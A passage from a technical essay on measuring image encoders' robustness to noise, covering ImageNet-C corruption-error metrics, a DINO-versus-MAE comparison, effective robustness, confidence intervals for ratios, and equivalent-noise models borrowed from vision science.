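where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. The relative version first subtracts each classifier's clean error:

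relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

Averaging this over the corruptions gives the relative mCE. The original paper prints the formula without the square brackets, so as printed it subtracts the clean error once instead of five times. *DFM-X* (2023) includes the brackets, and only that version reproduces the published values.

The two measures can diverge, as they do for ResNet-50. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6 per cent and ResNet-50's is about 70.9, which gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80. Their clean errors are 43.5 and 23.9 per cent, so noise adds 45.1 points to AlexNet's error and 47.0 to ResNet-50's, for a relative corruption error of 104. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet under noise, but noise raises its error rate slightly more. Over all corruptions, its mCE is 76.7 and its relative mCE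 is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness "in itself" barely changed between the two networks. Some later designs did improve it, such as DenseNet-121, which has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6 per cent) but an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8.

A small denominator can inflate the relative score. For JPEG compression, the denominator is only 17.2 points, the increase in AlexNet's error. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has an error increase of about 39 points under JPEG compression and 53 under Gaussian noise, but its relative corruption error is 229 for JPEG and 118 for noise. Without the JPEG figure, its relative mCE would be 110 instead of 117.9.

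The baseline also sets how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error is 56.5 per cent for changes in brightness and 92.3 per cent for impulse noise, so one point of error on brightness adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one point on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) writes the formulas for any baseline model, but a different baseline would change these weights and could reverse the order of two methods with close scores. Even scores that share AlexNet as a baseline may not match across papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have run ImageNet-C through slightly different pipelines, and it takes its own AlexNet figures from another paper.

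Mixing normalised and raw errors can make the worse method look better. A table by Chhipa and colleagues lists an "mCE" of 70.5 for SwAV and 76.7 for a supervised ResNet-50. The supervised row repeats the AlexNet-normalised values of Hendrycks and Dietterich, but SwAV's row appears to contain raw errors. SwAV's entry for brightness is 41. If that were a normalised value, its raw error would be 41 per cent of AlexNet's 56.5 per cent, or 23 per cent, which is lower than SwAV's clean error of 29.5 per cent. In raw errors, the supervised network averages about 61 per cent over the 15 standard corruptions, which is better than SwAV's 73 per cent.

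Summing over severities hides the severities at which methods differ. If a method gets 20 per cent of images wrong at severity 1 and the baseline gets 40 per cent wrong, but both get 90 per cent wrong at severity 5, the method makes half as many errors at severity 1, yet the ratio of the sums is 110/130 = 0.85, because the equal errors at severity 5 pull it towards 1. When one method is better at low severities and the other at high severities, the differences can cancel completely. Errors of 30, 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent add up to 300, and so do errors of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, so both methods would have the same corruption error. A single sum also loses information about the encoders tested by Chhipa and colleagues, which formed separate groups at low severities and converged at the highest. A table of scores at every severity keeps this information and takes up little space.

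### DINO against MAE, severity by severity

Van Assel and colleagues report results separately for each noise severity. Their theory predicts that joint-embedding methods are more robust to strong irrelevant noise than reconstruction methods, and they test this with DINO and MAE. The linear-probe accuracies under Gaussian noise are below, with ratios calculated from them.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
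|---|---|---|---|
| DINO accuracy, % | 67.6 | 62.4 | 59.0 |
| MAE accuracy, % | 61.6 | 46.7 | 44.8 |
| DINO accuracy / MAE accuracy | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| MAE errors / DINO errors | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| DINO retention from severity 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MAE retention from severity 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The accuracy ratio of 1.32 means that at severity 5, probes on DINO's representations gave about a third more correct answers than probes on MAE's. DINO was already 1.10 times as accurate at severity 1, so part of that lead does not come from the added noise. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, which is the ratio of DINO's retention to MAE's.

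The drops give the largest ratio. From severity 1 to 5, MAE's relative drop was 2.1 times DINO's. In percentage points, MAE lost 16.8 and DINO lost 8.6, a ratio of 1.95. Either ratio supports the claim that MAE lost about twice as much over this range, but MAE never made more than 1.42 times as many errors as DINO.

MAE's disadvantage grew with noise only up to severity 3. Between severities 1 and 3, MAE lost 14.9 points and DINO lost 5.2. Between severities 3 and 5, MAE lost 1.9 points and DINO lost 3.4, so the gap narrowed by 1.5 points.

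Van Assel and colleagues also tested pixelation and zoom blur. The accuracy ratio rose there too, from 1.06 to 1.29 under pixelation and from 1.08 to 1.27 under zoom blur. Because the same pattern appears under three corruptions, it is less likely to be an accident of one pair of training runs. They report average accuracy drops of 25.1 per cent for MAE and 10.5 per cent for DINO. These are relative drops, and in percentage points the averages are 15.9 and 7.2.

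The table has no clean scores, so we can't calculate true retention from it. Even severity 1 has noise with σ = 0.08 if the standard ImageNet-C settings apply. If DINO and MAE both had a clean accuracy of 75 per cent, retention at severity 5 would be 0.79 for DINO and 0.60 for MAE. If MAE's clean accuracy was 62 per cent instead, its retention would be 0.72, and most of the apparent difference in robustness would be a difference in clean accuracy.

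Even "retention from severity 1" uses "retention" loosely, because each severity apparently had its own encoder, trained on images corrupted at that severity. Appendix D.1 of the paper describes a fixed corrupted dataset for each experiment, "consistent across epochs" (passes through the training data). If so, the fall from 61.6 to 44.8 would be a difference between two MAE encoders, one trained on mildly noisy photographs and the other on very noisy ones.

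DINO and MAE both use the vision transformer ViT-B/16, whereas BYOL uses a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. BYOL's accuracy at severity 5 is 56.4 per cent, 1.26 times MAE's, but the table doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the network.

The labels are also inconsistent. The caption lists the dataset as ImageNet, which normally means 1,000 classes, but the text lists it as ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. The caption also names SimCLR where the table has BYOL. The number of classes hardly affects the chance-corrected ratio, which is 1.32 at severity 5 whether chance accuracy is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. But the ratios are less precise if the dataset is ImageNet-100, because it has a tenth as many test photographs.

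### When clean accuracy explains the gap

DINO's lead at severity 1 raises a general problem, which is that a method with better clean accuracy usually has better noisy accuracy too, even without any special resistance to noise. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on changed data, after applying the probit transformation Φ⁻¹, which stretches the ends of the scale. For many kinds of change, the points fell close to a straight line. For 790 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on foggy images, the line's R² was 0.99.

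A simple model explains the line. Let two equally common classes have averages μ and −μ, with the same spread s in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w then has accuracy Φ(w·μ / (s‖w‖)). If a change in the data multiplies the spread by γ, the quantity in brackets is divided by γ whatever w is, so

Φ⁻¹(noisy accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) / γ.

With γ = 2, noise lowers one classifier's accuracy from 84.1 to 69.1 per cent and a better classifier's from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent. Their accuracy ratio under noise is 1.22, and the better classifier's retention is 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the other, although the same rule produced both drops. Comparing retention therefore does not fully remove the effect of clean accuracy.

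Independent pixel noise is an exception. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together, R² rose to 0.93. Their model offers a possible explanation. Suppose two classifiers each use a single direction. In the first classifier's direction, the class averages are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1. In the second's, all these values are a tenth as large. Both classifiers have a clean accuracy of 84 per cent. Independent noise with σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to the variance in both directions, which lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81 per cent and the second's to 58 per cent. In photographs, fine detail has much less variance than broad patches of light and dark, so classifiers that depend on fine detail should lose more accuracy.

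Clean accuracy therefore predicts performance under Gaussian noise less well than under most other changes, so methods with similar clean accuracy can differ more in their accuracy under this noise. How much more they can differ probably depends on the dataset, since for every corruption the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy was closer to a line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this kind of trend into a score. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on changed images from clean accuracy x:

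β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b),

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and w and b are fitted numbers. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on changed images − β(clean accuracy).

If w = 1 and b = −1, the curve predicts 59.5 per cent accuracy under noise for a model with 80 per cent clean accuracy, and 76.8 per cent for one with 90. If the models score 65 and 75 per cent under noise, their effective robustness is +5.5 and −1.8 points. The 80 per cent model withstands noise better than the curve predicts, but the 90 per cent model is still the better choice for noisy photographs.

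For this reason Taori and colleagues pair ρ with relative robustness, τ, which is the change in a given model's accuracy on altered images after a robustness technique is applied. A useful technique should make both positive. Adversarial training did not do this on neighbouring video frames. On one set of videos, the adversarially trained models averaged a ρ of +6.7 points and a τ of −8.5 points, because the training had lowered their clean accuracy even more than their accuracy on the altered frames.

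The reliability of effective robustness depends on the curve used to calculate it. Fitting that curve takes many ordinary models (78 in that study), so a researcher who has only two encoders can't use this measure. When the points scatter widely, as they do for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, an ordinary model can lie far above the curve.

The result also depends on which clean test supplies x. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes CLIP models as lying well above the line for models trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) questioned whether ImageNet accuracy was a fair baseline for models trained on other images. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned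 photographs, and tested both on newly collected pictures. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the clean test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score poorly on a clean test unlike its training data, which lowers the accuracy predicted for it on the shifted test and so makes it look more robust.

They instead predict accuracy on the shifted data from both clean accuracies, x and y, with expit(w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b). In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set modeled on CIFAR-10, the effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6, which is strong evidence that part of the earlier advantage came from the choice of test. The experiments used natural changes in the data rather than added noise, but the objection applies equally to a noise comparison between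 encoders trained on different collections.

### How precise a ratio is

A ratio calculated from a finite set of photographs needs a confidence interval. It is easiest to work with its logarithm, because log 2 and log 0.5 are equally far from zero and swapping A and B only changes the sign. For a ratio r = a_A/a_B,

variance of log r ≈ V_A/a_A² + V_B/a_B² − 2C/(a_A a_B),

where V_A and V_B are the variances of the two measured accuracies and C is their covariance. The 95 per cent interval runs from r × exp(−1.96s) to r × exp(1.96s), where s is the square root of this variance.

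For DINO and MAE at severity 5, r is 1.32. If the test set was the ImageNet-100 validation set, which has 5,000 photographs, and the two accuracies are independent, then s is 0.020 and the interval for r is 1.27 to 1.37. The ratio of relative drops, 2.1, is the most striking in the comparison but also the least precise. Its interval is much wider, from about 1.7 to 2.7, because each drop is a small difference between two uncertain scores.

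Both encoders were presumably tested on the same photographs, which these intervals don't account for. Encoders tend to fail on the same difficult photographs, which makes C positive and the interval narrower. If the correlation between DINO's and MAE's correct answers were 0.5, the interval for the accuracy ratio would be 1.28 to 1.35.

A paired bootstrap takes account of this without a formula. The researcher draws 5,000 photographs at random from the 5,000 in the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio from both encoders' answers on that sample. After perhaps 10,000 samples, the middle 95 per cent of the ratios form the interval. Each draw must keep all versions of a photograph together, both the clean one and the noisy ones at every severity. Treating ImageNet-C's 75 versions of each picture as separate photographs would make the interval far too narrow. For effective robustness,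 the fitted curve is uncertain too, and Taori and colleagues refitted theirs on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

Resampling the photographs shows how precisely the test measured these two trained encoders. A claim about DINO and MAE as training methods also has to allow for the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Suppose three runs of a method score 56, 59 and 62 per cent. Their average is 59, with a 95 per cent interval of about 52 to 66. For a single encoder that scores 59 per cent on 5,000 photographs, the interval is 57.6 to 60.4. Testing on more photographs can't reduce the variation between runs, so the researcher has to train several encoders with each method, and can then compare the average logarithms of their scores.

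Models with the same clean accuracy differ more in robustness on some tasks than on others. Miller and colleagues trained several kinds of model, with many random seeds, to detect tumours in tissue samples. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on samples from hospitals seen in training were between about 50 and 95 per cent accurate on samples from a new hospital. The range stayed wide after they averaged ten runs of each model, so the seeds were not the only cause. Van Assel and colleagues report using five seeds for their CIFAR-10 experiments, but they don't report the number of seeds or include error bars for their comparison of DINO and MAE.

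A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. This happens to chance-corrected ratios at high noise, and to ratios of drops at low noise, where neither encoder has lost much accuracy. Suppose encoder A gets 15 per cent right and encoder B gets 11 per cent in a ten-class test with 5,000 photographs. The chance-corrected ratio is (15 − 10)/(11 − 10) = 5. But B is 1 point above chance with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 1.87, so even if A's score were exact, the ratio could be between 2.7 and 38. With 1,000 photographs, B's interval includes zero and the ratio has no upper limit.

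Taking the logarithm does not help here, because the ratio is negative, and so has no logarithm, in any bootstrap sample where B falls below chance. Leaving out those samples would hide the cases that make the ratio uncertain. Fieller's method instead tests each possible ratio r and keeps those for which A's corrected score minus r times B's is statistically compatible with zero. The resulting interval can be unbounded, because the data may not limit how large the ratio is. The difference is then more informative than the ratio. Here, A is 4 points more accurate than B, with an interval of about 2.7 to 5.3 points if the errors are independent.

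## Why high noise separates methods, and where it stops doing so

Two encoders can have almost the same accuracy on clean photographs but very different accuracy on noisy ones. If the noise keeps growing, both fall to chance accuracy and the difference disappears. A two-class model reproduces this pattern and helps find the noise levels at which a ratio is informative.

### A two-class model

Suppose a linear probe gives each photograph a score and returns "dog" if the score is above a threshold and "cat" if it is below. Within each class the scores have a Gaussian distribution, with the same variance for both classes. The discriminability d′ is the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. In the model,

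d′² = S / (c + kσ²).

The signal strength S is the squared distance between the two averages. The encoder's own variability, c, is the variance of the scores among clean photographs of one class. Input noise with variance σ² adds kσ² to the variance of the scores, so the constant k measures how much of the noise the encoder passes on. If the classes are equally common and the threshold is halfway between the averages, accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

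For weak noise, k is the average of ‖Jᵀw‖², where J is the encoder's Jacobian and w is the probe's weights. Movement of the representation perpendicular to w therefore does not add to k.

Let S be 16 for both encoders, which is always possible by rescaling the probe's scores. Encoder A has c = 1 and k = 0.5, and encoder B has c = 0.5 and k = 2. B separates clean photographs better but passes on four times as much noise variance. The units of σ² are arbitrary, and the intervals assume the two encoders' errors are independent.

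| σ² | A's accuracy, % | B's accuracy, % | A's lead, points | d′² of A / d′² of B | 95% interval for this ratio, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 99.8 | −2.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| 1 | 94.9 | 89.7 | 5.2 | 1.67 | 1.55 to 1.79 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 75.4 | 12.2 | 2.83 | 2.6 to 3.1 |
| 16 | 74.8 | 63.7 | 11.0 | 3.61 | 3.1 to 4.2 |
| 100 | 61.0 | 55.6 | 5.4 | 3.93 | 2.7 to 5.8 |
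| 1,600 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 1.4 | 4.00 | 1.0 to 45 |

The ratio of d′² is (0.5 + 2σ²)/(1 + 0.5σ²). Without noise it equals c_B/c_A = 0.5, which depends only on how the encoders treat clean photographs. As the noise grows, the terms with c matter less and the ratio approaches k_B/k_A = 4, which depends only on how much noise each encoder passes on. The curves cross at σ² = 1/3, where both encoders are 96.8 per cent accurate. A researcher who tested only below this noise level would conclude that B was better and learn little about how either encoder handles noise.

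A's lead over B in accuracy peaks at about 12.7 percentage points near σ² = 6 and then shrinks, while the ratio of their d′² values keeps rising towards 4. The ratio of their accuracies is never large. At σ² = 16 it is 1.17, although A's d′² is 3.6 times B's.

At low noise, both scores are close to 100 per cent, so a ceiling effect can hide differences. In a test with 1,000 clean photographs, B would make about two errors on average. In roughly one in ten such tests, it would make none, and the estimate of d′ would be infinite.

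Near chance, a floor effect also makes methods hard to tell apart. At σ² = 1,600 the true ratio is almost exactly 4, but with 10,000 photographs Fieller's method gives an interval from 1.0 to 45. Measuring the ratio as precisely as at σ² = 16 would take about 90 times as many photographs. The true ratio is closest to k_B/k_A at the most extreme noise, but it is also hardest to estimate there.

Real classifiers can reach the floor abruptly. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested three networks on noisy photographs from 16 categories. At a noise width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labeled almost every photograph "bottle". Comparing their accuracy at that level would not show which network had kept more information from the photographs.

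### Comparing noise at equal accuracy

Another way to compare A and B is to find the noise at which each reaches a chosen accuracy. This keeps both encoders away from the ceiling and the floor. An accuracy of 75 per cent requires d′ = 1.35, so c + kσ² must equal 16/1.82 = 8.79. A reaches this at σ² = 15.6 and B at σ² = 4.1. A therefore tolerates 3.8 times as much noise variance as B (5.8 decibels more), which is close to the limiting ratio of 4.

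The ratio depends on the target accuracy, so the two have to be reported together. At 95 per cent, A tolerates only 2.0 times as much noise variance as B, because c still makes up most of the total variance for A. At 60 per cent the ratio is 4.0. At 98 per cent there is no ratio, because A does not reach that accuracy even on clean photographs. A target roughly halfway between chance and the weaker encoder's clean accuracy usually avoids both problems.

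Comparing noise levels at equal accuracy also gives a more practical ratio. If A works as well as B with 3.8 times the noise variance, a user can compare that ratio with the added noise of a cheaper camera or a shorter exposure. A ratio of accuracies, such as 1.17, depends on the number of classes and on how hard the photographs are. The noise ratio can be found from published curves by interpolation alone. In the scores reported by Van Assel and colleagues, DINO at a σ of a little over 0.2 matches MAE at σ = 0.08, assuming standard ImageNet-C settings.

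### Equivalent noise in the study of vision

Vision scientists have long used this kind of comparison to separate an observer's own noise from the noise in a picture. Electrical engineers developed the method to describe amplifiers. Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, explain how to apply it to people. They find the faintest letter that an observer can identify at a fixed accuracy, first on a blank background and then on a noisy one. The letter's contrast energy (its squared contrast summed over its area) at this threshold follows a straight line,

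E = D(N + N_eq),

where N is the strength of the displayed noise and D and N_eq are constants. N_eq is the equivalent input noise, the amount of noise in the picture that would have the same effect as the observer's own imperfections. Pelli and Farell knew of no exception to this line for white noise, which is equally strong at all spatial frequencies.

Two thresholds are enough to determine the line. If the threshold is E₀ without noise and E in noise of strength N, then N_eq = N·E₀/(E − E₀) and D = (E − E₀)/N. For example, if the threshold is 1 without noise and 6 in noise of strength 10, then N_eq is 2 and D is 0.5.

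The two-class model has the same form. Solving it for the signal strength needed to reach a fixed d′ gives

S = d′²k(σ² + c/k),

so the equivalent noise is c/k, which is 2 for A and 0.25 for B. Noise well below this level hardly changes an encoder's accuracy, because the encoder's own variability is larger. That is why B's accuracy starts to fall sooner.

Two encoders with the same equivalent noise can differ greatly in accuracy, so a high equivalent noise is not a sign of robustness. Doubling both c and k, for example, leaves c/k unchanged but halves d′² at every noise level. A report of equivalent noise therefore has to include the second constant, D. Pelli and Farell compare D with that of an ideal observer, a program that uses the noisy picture as well as possible. An observer's high-noise efficiency is the ideal threshold divided by E − E₀. In the two-class model, this is the ideal observer's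 k divided by the encoder's. If the ideal k were 0.25, A would have an efficiency of 50 per cent and B 12.5 per cent.

Measuring equivalent noise and efficiency separately can show why two thresholds differ. One of Pelli and Farell's observers had very different thresholds for detecting a letter and for identifying it. The equivalent noise was about the same in both tasks, but efficiency was ten times lower for detection. Both tasks used the same eyes and early visual system, so it makes sense that only efficiency changed. A similar analysis of encoders could distinguish a method that passes on less noise from one that only separates clean photographs better.

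### How far the equivalent-noise model can be trusted

The formula assumes that an observer responds in proportion to the signal and that the observer's own noise has a fixed strength. Lu and Dosher (1999), in *Characterizing human perceptual inefficiencies with equivalent internal noise*, tested one consequence, that at any noise level the contrasts needed for two different accuracies should have the same ratio as the corresponding values of d′. Three people judged which way a striped patch tilted, at nine noise levels. The formula predicted that 75 per cent accuracy would need 1.75 times the contrast of 65 per cent accuracy. The measured ratios were much lower for all three people, between 1.24 and 1.29.

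Lu and Dosher therefore prefer a model with a curved response and multiplicative noise, which grows with the strength of the input. Researchers still use versions of it, as in *The temporal window of visual processing throughout adulthood*. Multiplicative noise would be hard to notice in an encoder comparison. Lu and Dosher cite an estimate by Burgess and Colborne that people's internal noise has 0.6 to 0.8 times the amplitude of the noise in the picture. Its variance is then 0.36 to 0.64 times that of the picture's noise, and its only effect in the two-class model would be to raise k by 36 to 64 per cent.

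Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, blame the test noise instead. White noise also excites parts of the visual system tuned to other patterns, which then suppress the response to the target. The simple model's predictions held in experiments they cite that randomly varied only the target's own contrast. More seriously, their own experiment showed that the equivalent-noise method can misidentify the cause of a difference in sensitivity. People see fine stripes less well than coarse ones, which under this method looks like the result of higher internal noise. Baldwin and colleagues gave the same five observers a second kind of test and found that the cause was actually a change in how the response levels off at high contrast.

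The objection applies even more strongly to neural networks. An encoder normally gives the same output for the same photograph, so c measures variation between photographs, and any equivalent noise summarises the encoder's behaviour. Researchers can inject real noise into hidden layers, as in *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026), but that is a different experiment. Encoders are also nonlinear, so noise can push the two class averages together. When it does, S falls as σ rises, and the fitted k absorbs the loss.

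A plot can test whether the model fits. It predicts

1/d′² = c/S + (k/S)σ²,

so 1/d′² should lie on a straight line when plotted against σ². The line's slope is k/S and its height at zero noise is c/S. With two equally common classes, d′ can be estimated as 2Φ⁻¹(accuracy). If the points bend, the constants depend on which noise levels the researcher used to fit them, and the measured curve is a better description than any fitted pair of numbers.

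### A network and a person compared

*Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) used grey CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise to compare a person with MSDNet, a neural network that classifies images and can stop early to answer with less computation. On the 0–1 scale, the estimated equivalent noise was 0.5 to 0.6 for the network and 0.04 for the person.

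They also compared the two at equal accuracy. The network at σ = 0.75 was roughly as accurate as the person at σ = 0.06. The ratio of noise variances is (0.06/0.75)², so they put human efficiency at 0.6 per cent of the network's. Neither noise level is far above the corresponding equivalent noise, which could distort this figure. But adding the estimated equivalent noise to each variance barely changes the figure, because the two variances exceed their equivalent noise by a similar factor.

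These numbers are rough. Kumbhar and colleagues read the equivalent noise off plotted curves, and their comparison across noise levels used one person, who knew the purpose of the experiment and had at most about a second to answer. They had also trained the network on images with noise up to σ = 0.15. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, people handled noise much better than the networks. A noise width of 0.1 lowered human accuracy from 80.5 to 75.1 per cent and that of VGG-16, the best of the three networks, from 89.9 to 44.0. Training on noise is a plausible reason for the reversal, given how much it helps on ImageNet-C, but the two experiments also used different images and time limits. Neither result shows that networks or people handle noise better in general.

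### Why strong noise should favour joint embedding

The two-class model takes k as given. Van Assel and colleagues offer a theory of why training methods might differ in how much noise ends up in their representations. They analyse linear encoders trained on data that vary along some directions because of the signal and along others because of irrelevant noise. The encoder can keep only as many directions as there are signal directions, and they examine whether it keeps the signal ones.

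Their training views have two random parts. The first is an ordinary alteration unrelated to the noise in the data. The second has the same distribution as that noise, multiplied by α, which they call the alignment between augmentation and noise. A larger α gives the encoder a clearer training signal about what to ignore.

The closed-form solutions show which directions each method keeps. Let v be the variance of the training data along a direction and a the variance that the random alterations add there. Reconstruction keeps the directions with the largest v/√(v + a), and joint embedding keeps those with the largest v/(v + a). Multiplying v and a by 100 multiplies the first expression by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. A decoder has to reproduce whatever varies most in the photograph, even if it is noise. A joint-embedding method only compares two views, so it favours directions that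 the alterations disturb least relative to their total variance.

Suppose there is one signal direction with variance s, where the ordinary alteration has variance t. In a noise direction, the noise has variance λ and the ordinary alteration has variance u, so the two parts of the alteration add up to u + α²λ. Requiring the signal direction to rank first gives the conditions in Propositions 4.3 and 4.4 for unlimited training data:

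reconstruction: α² > λ(s + t)/s² − u/λ − 1

joint embedding: α² > t/s − u/λ

The first threshold grows roughly in proportion to λ, while the second levels off at t/s. With s = 4, t = 1 and u = 0.1, the smallest sufficient values of α² are:

| Noise variance λ | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 3.99 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 30.25 | 0.25 |

Corollary 4.5 gives the point where the advantage switches as η²/δ. Here η is the smallest value of s/√(s + t) among the signal directions, and δ is the smallest value of s/(s + t). With one signal direction,

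η²/δ = [s²/(s + t)] / [s/(s + t)] = s,

so the switch comes exactly where the noise variance equals the signal variance, at λ = 4 in the example. With several signal directions that all receive the same t, it comes at the variance of the weakest one. Below the switch reconstruction needs less alignment, and above it joint embedding does. If some noise directions lie above the switch and others below, the corollary does not determine which method needs less.

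At λ = 16, the two methods differ only when α² is between 0.24 and 3.99. Both recover the right direction above this range and both fail below it, so the method with the lower requirement is not always more accurate. Strong noise separates the methods because it widens this range. But if an experiment's training views contain nothing like the noise, its α² could fall below the range, and the theory then predicts that both methods fail, however strong the noise is.

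Van Assel and colleagues tested the formulas with linear encoders on MNIST digits, adding noise whose largest variance was 10³ in the weak condition and 10⁶ in the strong one. They compared probe losses for encoders trained on clean and on noisy data. Under weak noise, reconstruction did well with almost any augmentation. Under strong noise, it needed augmentations closely aligned with the noise, while joint embedding needed only moderate alignment. Results were similar on two other image datasets and on single-cell gene-activity data. This is good evidence that the limiting formulas describe finite samples, but the tests used the same linear models and kind of noise as the proofs. Among the deep networks, DINO led MAE even at the mildest severity, so that comparison does not show the predicted advantage for reconstruction.

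In the theory, signal and noise also lie in separate directions. Independent pixel noise has variance σ² in every direction, so no choice of directions can remove the noise that overlaps the signal. Photographs vary less in fine detail than in broad patches, so noise at a single σ can be weaker than the signal in the patches and much stronger than the signal in the detail. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB for the whole photograph therefore does not mark the switch between methods.

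### Images that look stable until the noise gets stronger

Rankings by drift can also change as noise grows. Xing and colleagues found that adversarially altered images drift unusually little under weak noise, which they call "false stability". Their finding is based on averages over 100 images from each of 16 datasets.

Their explanation uses the weak-noise approximation based on the Jacobian. They argue that an altered image already lies far along the direction in which the encoder responds most, so random noise, which is spread over all directions, adds little. This is plausible, but low drift requires the encoder's derivatives to be smaller at the altered image, and the argument does not prove that they are. The approximation also fails under strong noise.

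*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured drift over a wider range of noise on eight datasets. Under weak noise, the altered images again drifted slightly less than clean ones, but as the noise grew, they drifted much more. The same reversal occurred with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes of colour and geometry. It largely disappeared in two versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial changes.

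Malik and colleagues suggest that an altered image sits in a small, isolated region of the representation space, and that weak noise leaves it there while strong noise pushes it out, often back towards the images it came from. CLIP's accuracy on the altered images supports this, rising from 0.01 per cent without added noise to 60.5 per cent with strong uniform noise. The two resistant models did not show the reversal, which also fits the explanation, but neither result is direct evidence of the region itself.

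Malik and colleagues used the reversal to improve an earlier defence, which treated low drift under weak noise as a warning sign and often intervened on clean images by mistake. When they used high drift under stronger noise as the warning sign instead, accuracy on clean images rose from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent, and accuracy on altered images stayed at about 70 per cent. Their tests assumed an attacker who did not know about the defence.

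The "strong" noise in the warning test was uniform noise of up to 24/255, which has a σ of about 0.054 on the 0–1 scale and is milder than ImageNet-C's lowest Gaussian severity. A study that starts at severity 1 could therefore miss the weak-noise half of the pattern. The experiment also compares two kinds of image under one encoder, so it doesn't show how often two encoders swap ranks. It does show that a single noise level can give the wrong order for drift, just as measuring accuracy at σ² = 0.1 would give the wrong order for A and B at σ² = 16.

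### Where stronger noise stops helping

Strong noise can destroy so much of the photograph that differences between encoders lose their practical value even before scores reach chance. Suppose the ideal observer has k = 0.25 and no variability of its own. At σ² = 1,600 it would be right only 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 for A and 51.4 for B. A's d′² is still four times B's, but neither encoder could support a useful dog detector at this noise level.

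Clipping also limits how strong the noise can get. A pixel between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so beyond a certain point a larger σ mainly removes contrast, and the test increasingly measures how well an encoder works on low-contrast images. Lu and Dosher kept the standard deviation of their noise to at most 33 per cent of the maximum contrast so that the noise would stay Gaussian. For a mid-grey pixel, that limit is a σ of about 0.17 on the 0–1 scale, and severities 3 to 5 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise exceed it.

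The informative noise levels may also be far from those that occur in use. If a camera produces noise with σ² = 0.1, A is 97.4 per cent accurate and B 99.2 per cent, so B makes about a third as many errors. Someone who chose A because it tolerates 3.8 times the noise variance at 75 per cent accuracy would get the worse encoder for that camera. The high-noise ratio is useful for studying how the encoders work, but the choice between them depends on their scores at the expected noise level.

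### Choosing a range and reporting the curve

Pelli and Farell recommend using enough noise to at least double the threshold energy. Once the threshold energy has risen fourfold, the observer's own noise no longer noticeably affects the efficiency estimate. They also warn that too much noise makes the threshold impossible to measure. In the two-class model, a fourfold increase means that d′² has fallen to a quarter of its clean value, at σ² = 3c/k. This is 6 for A and 0.75 for B, so the range for comparing them starts at 6.

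The upper end of the usable noise range depends on the number of photographs. One reasonable limit is the level at which the weaker encoder is still ten standard errors above chance, which keeps the uncertainty in its d′² to a factor of about one and a half in either direction. With 10,000 photographs, B reaches this limit at 55 per cent accuracy and σ² = 128. With 1,000 photographs, it reaches the limit at 65 per cent and σ² = 13. The smaller test is therefore usable only from σ² = 6 to 13, and a grid with widely spaced levels could miss that range. An easier task extends the range upwards, because a larger S keeps both encoders above chance at higher noise levels.

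One σ may not suit every photograph in a test. When Pelli and Farell used the same noise for letters of all sizes, it made the smallest letters invisible and hardly affected the largest. They solved this by scaling the noise with the letter. An average over photographs can similarly mix pictures where accuracy is at the floor with pictures where it is at the ceiling. Setting the noise relative to each picture's contrast reduces the problem, and separate curves for large and small objects show how much of it remains.

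The pilot run that sets the range should use different photographs from the final test, so that the choice of levels doesn't favour the encoder that happened to do well in the pilot. The grid should include zero noise, the levels expected in use, and several levels inside the informative range. Levels where performance is closer to chance can stay on the plot to show where each encoder fails, but should not be used in ratios.

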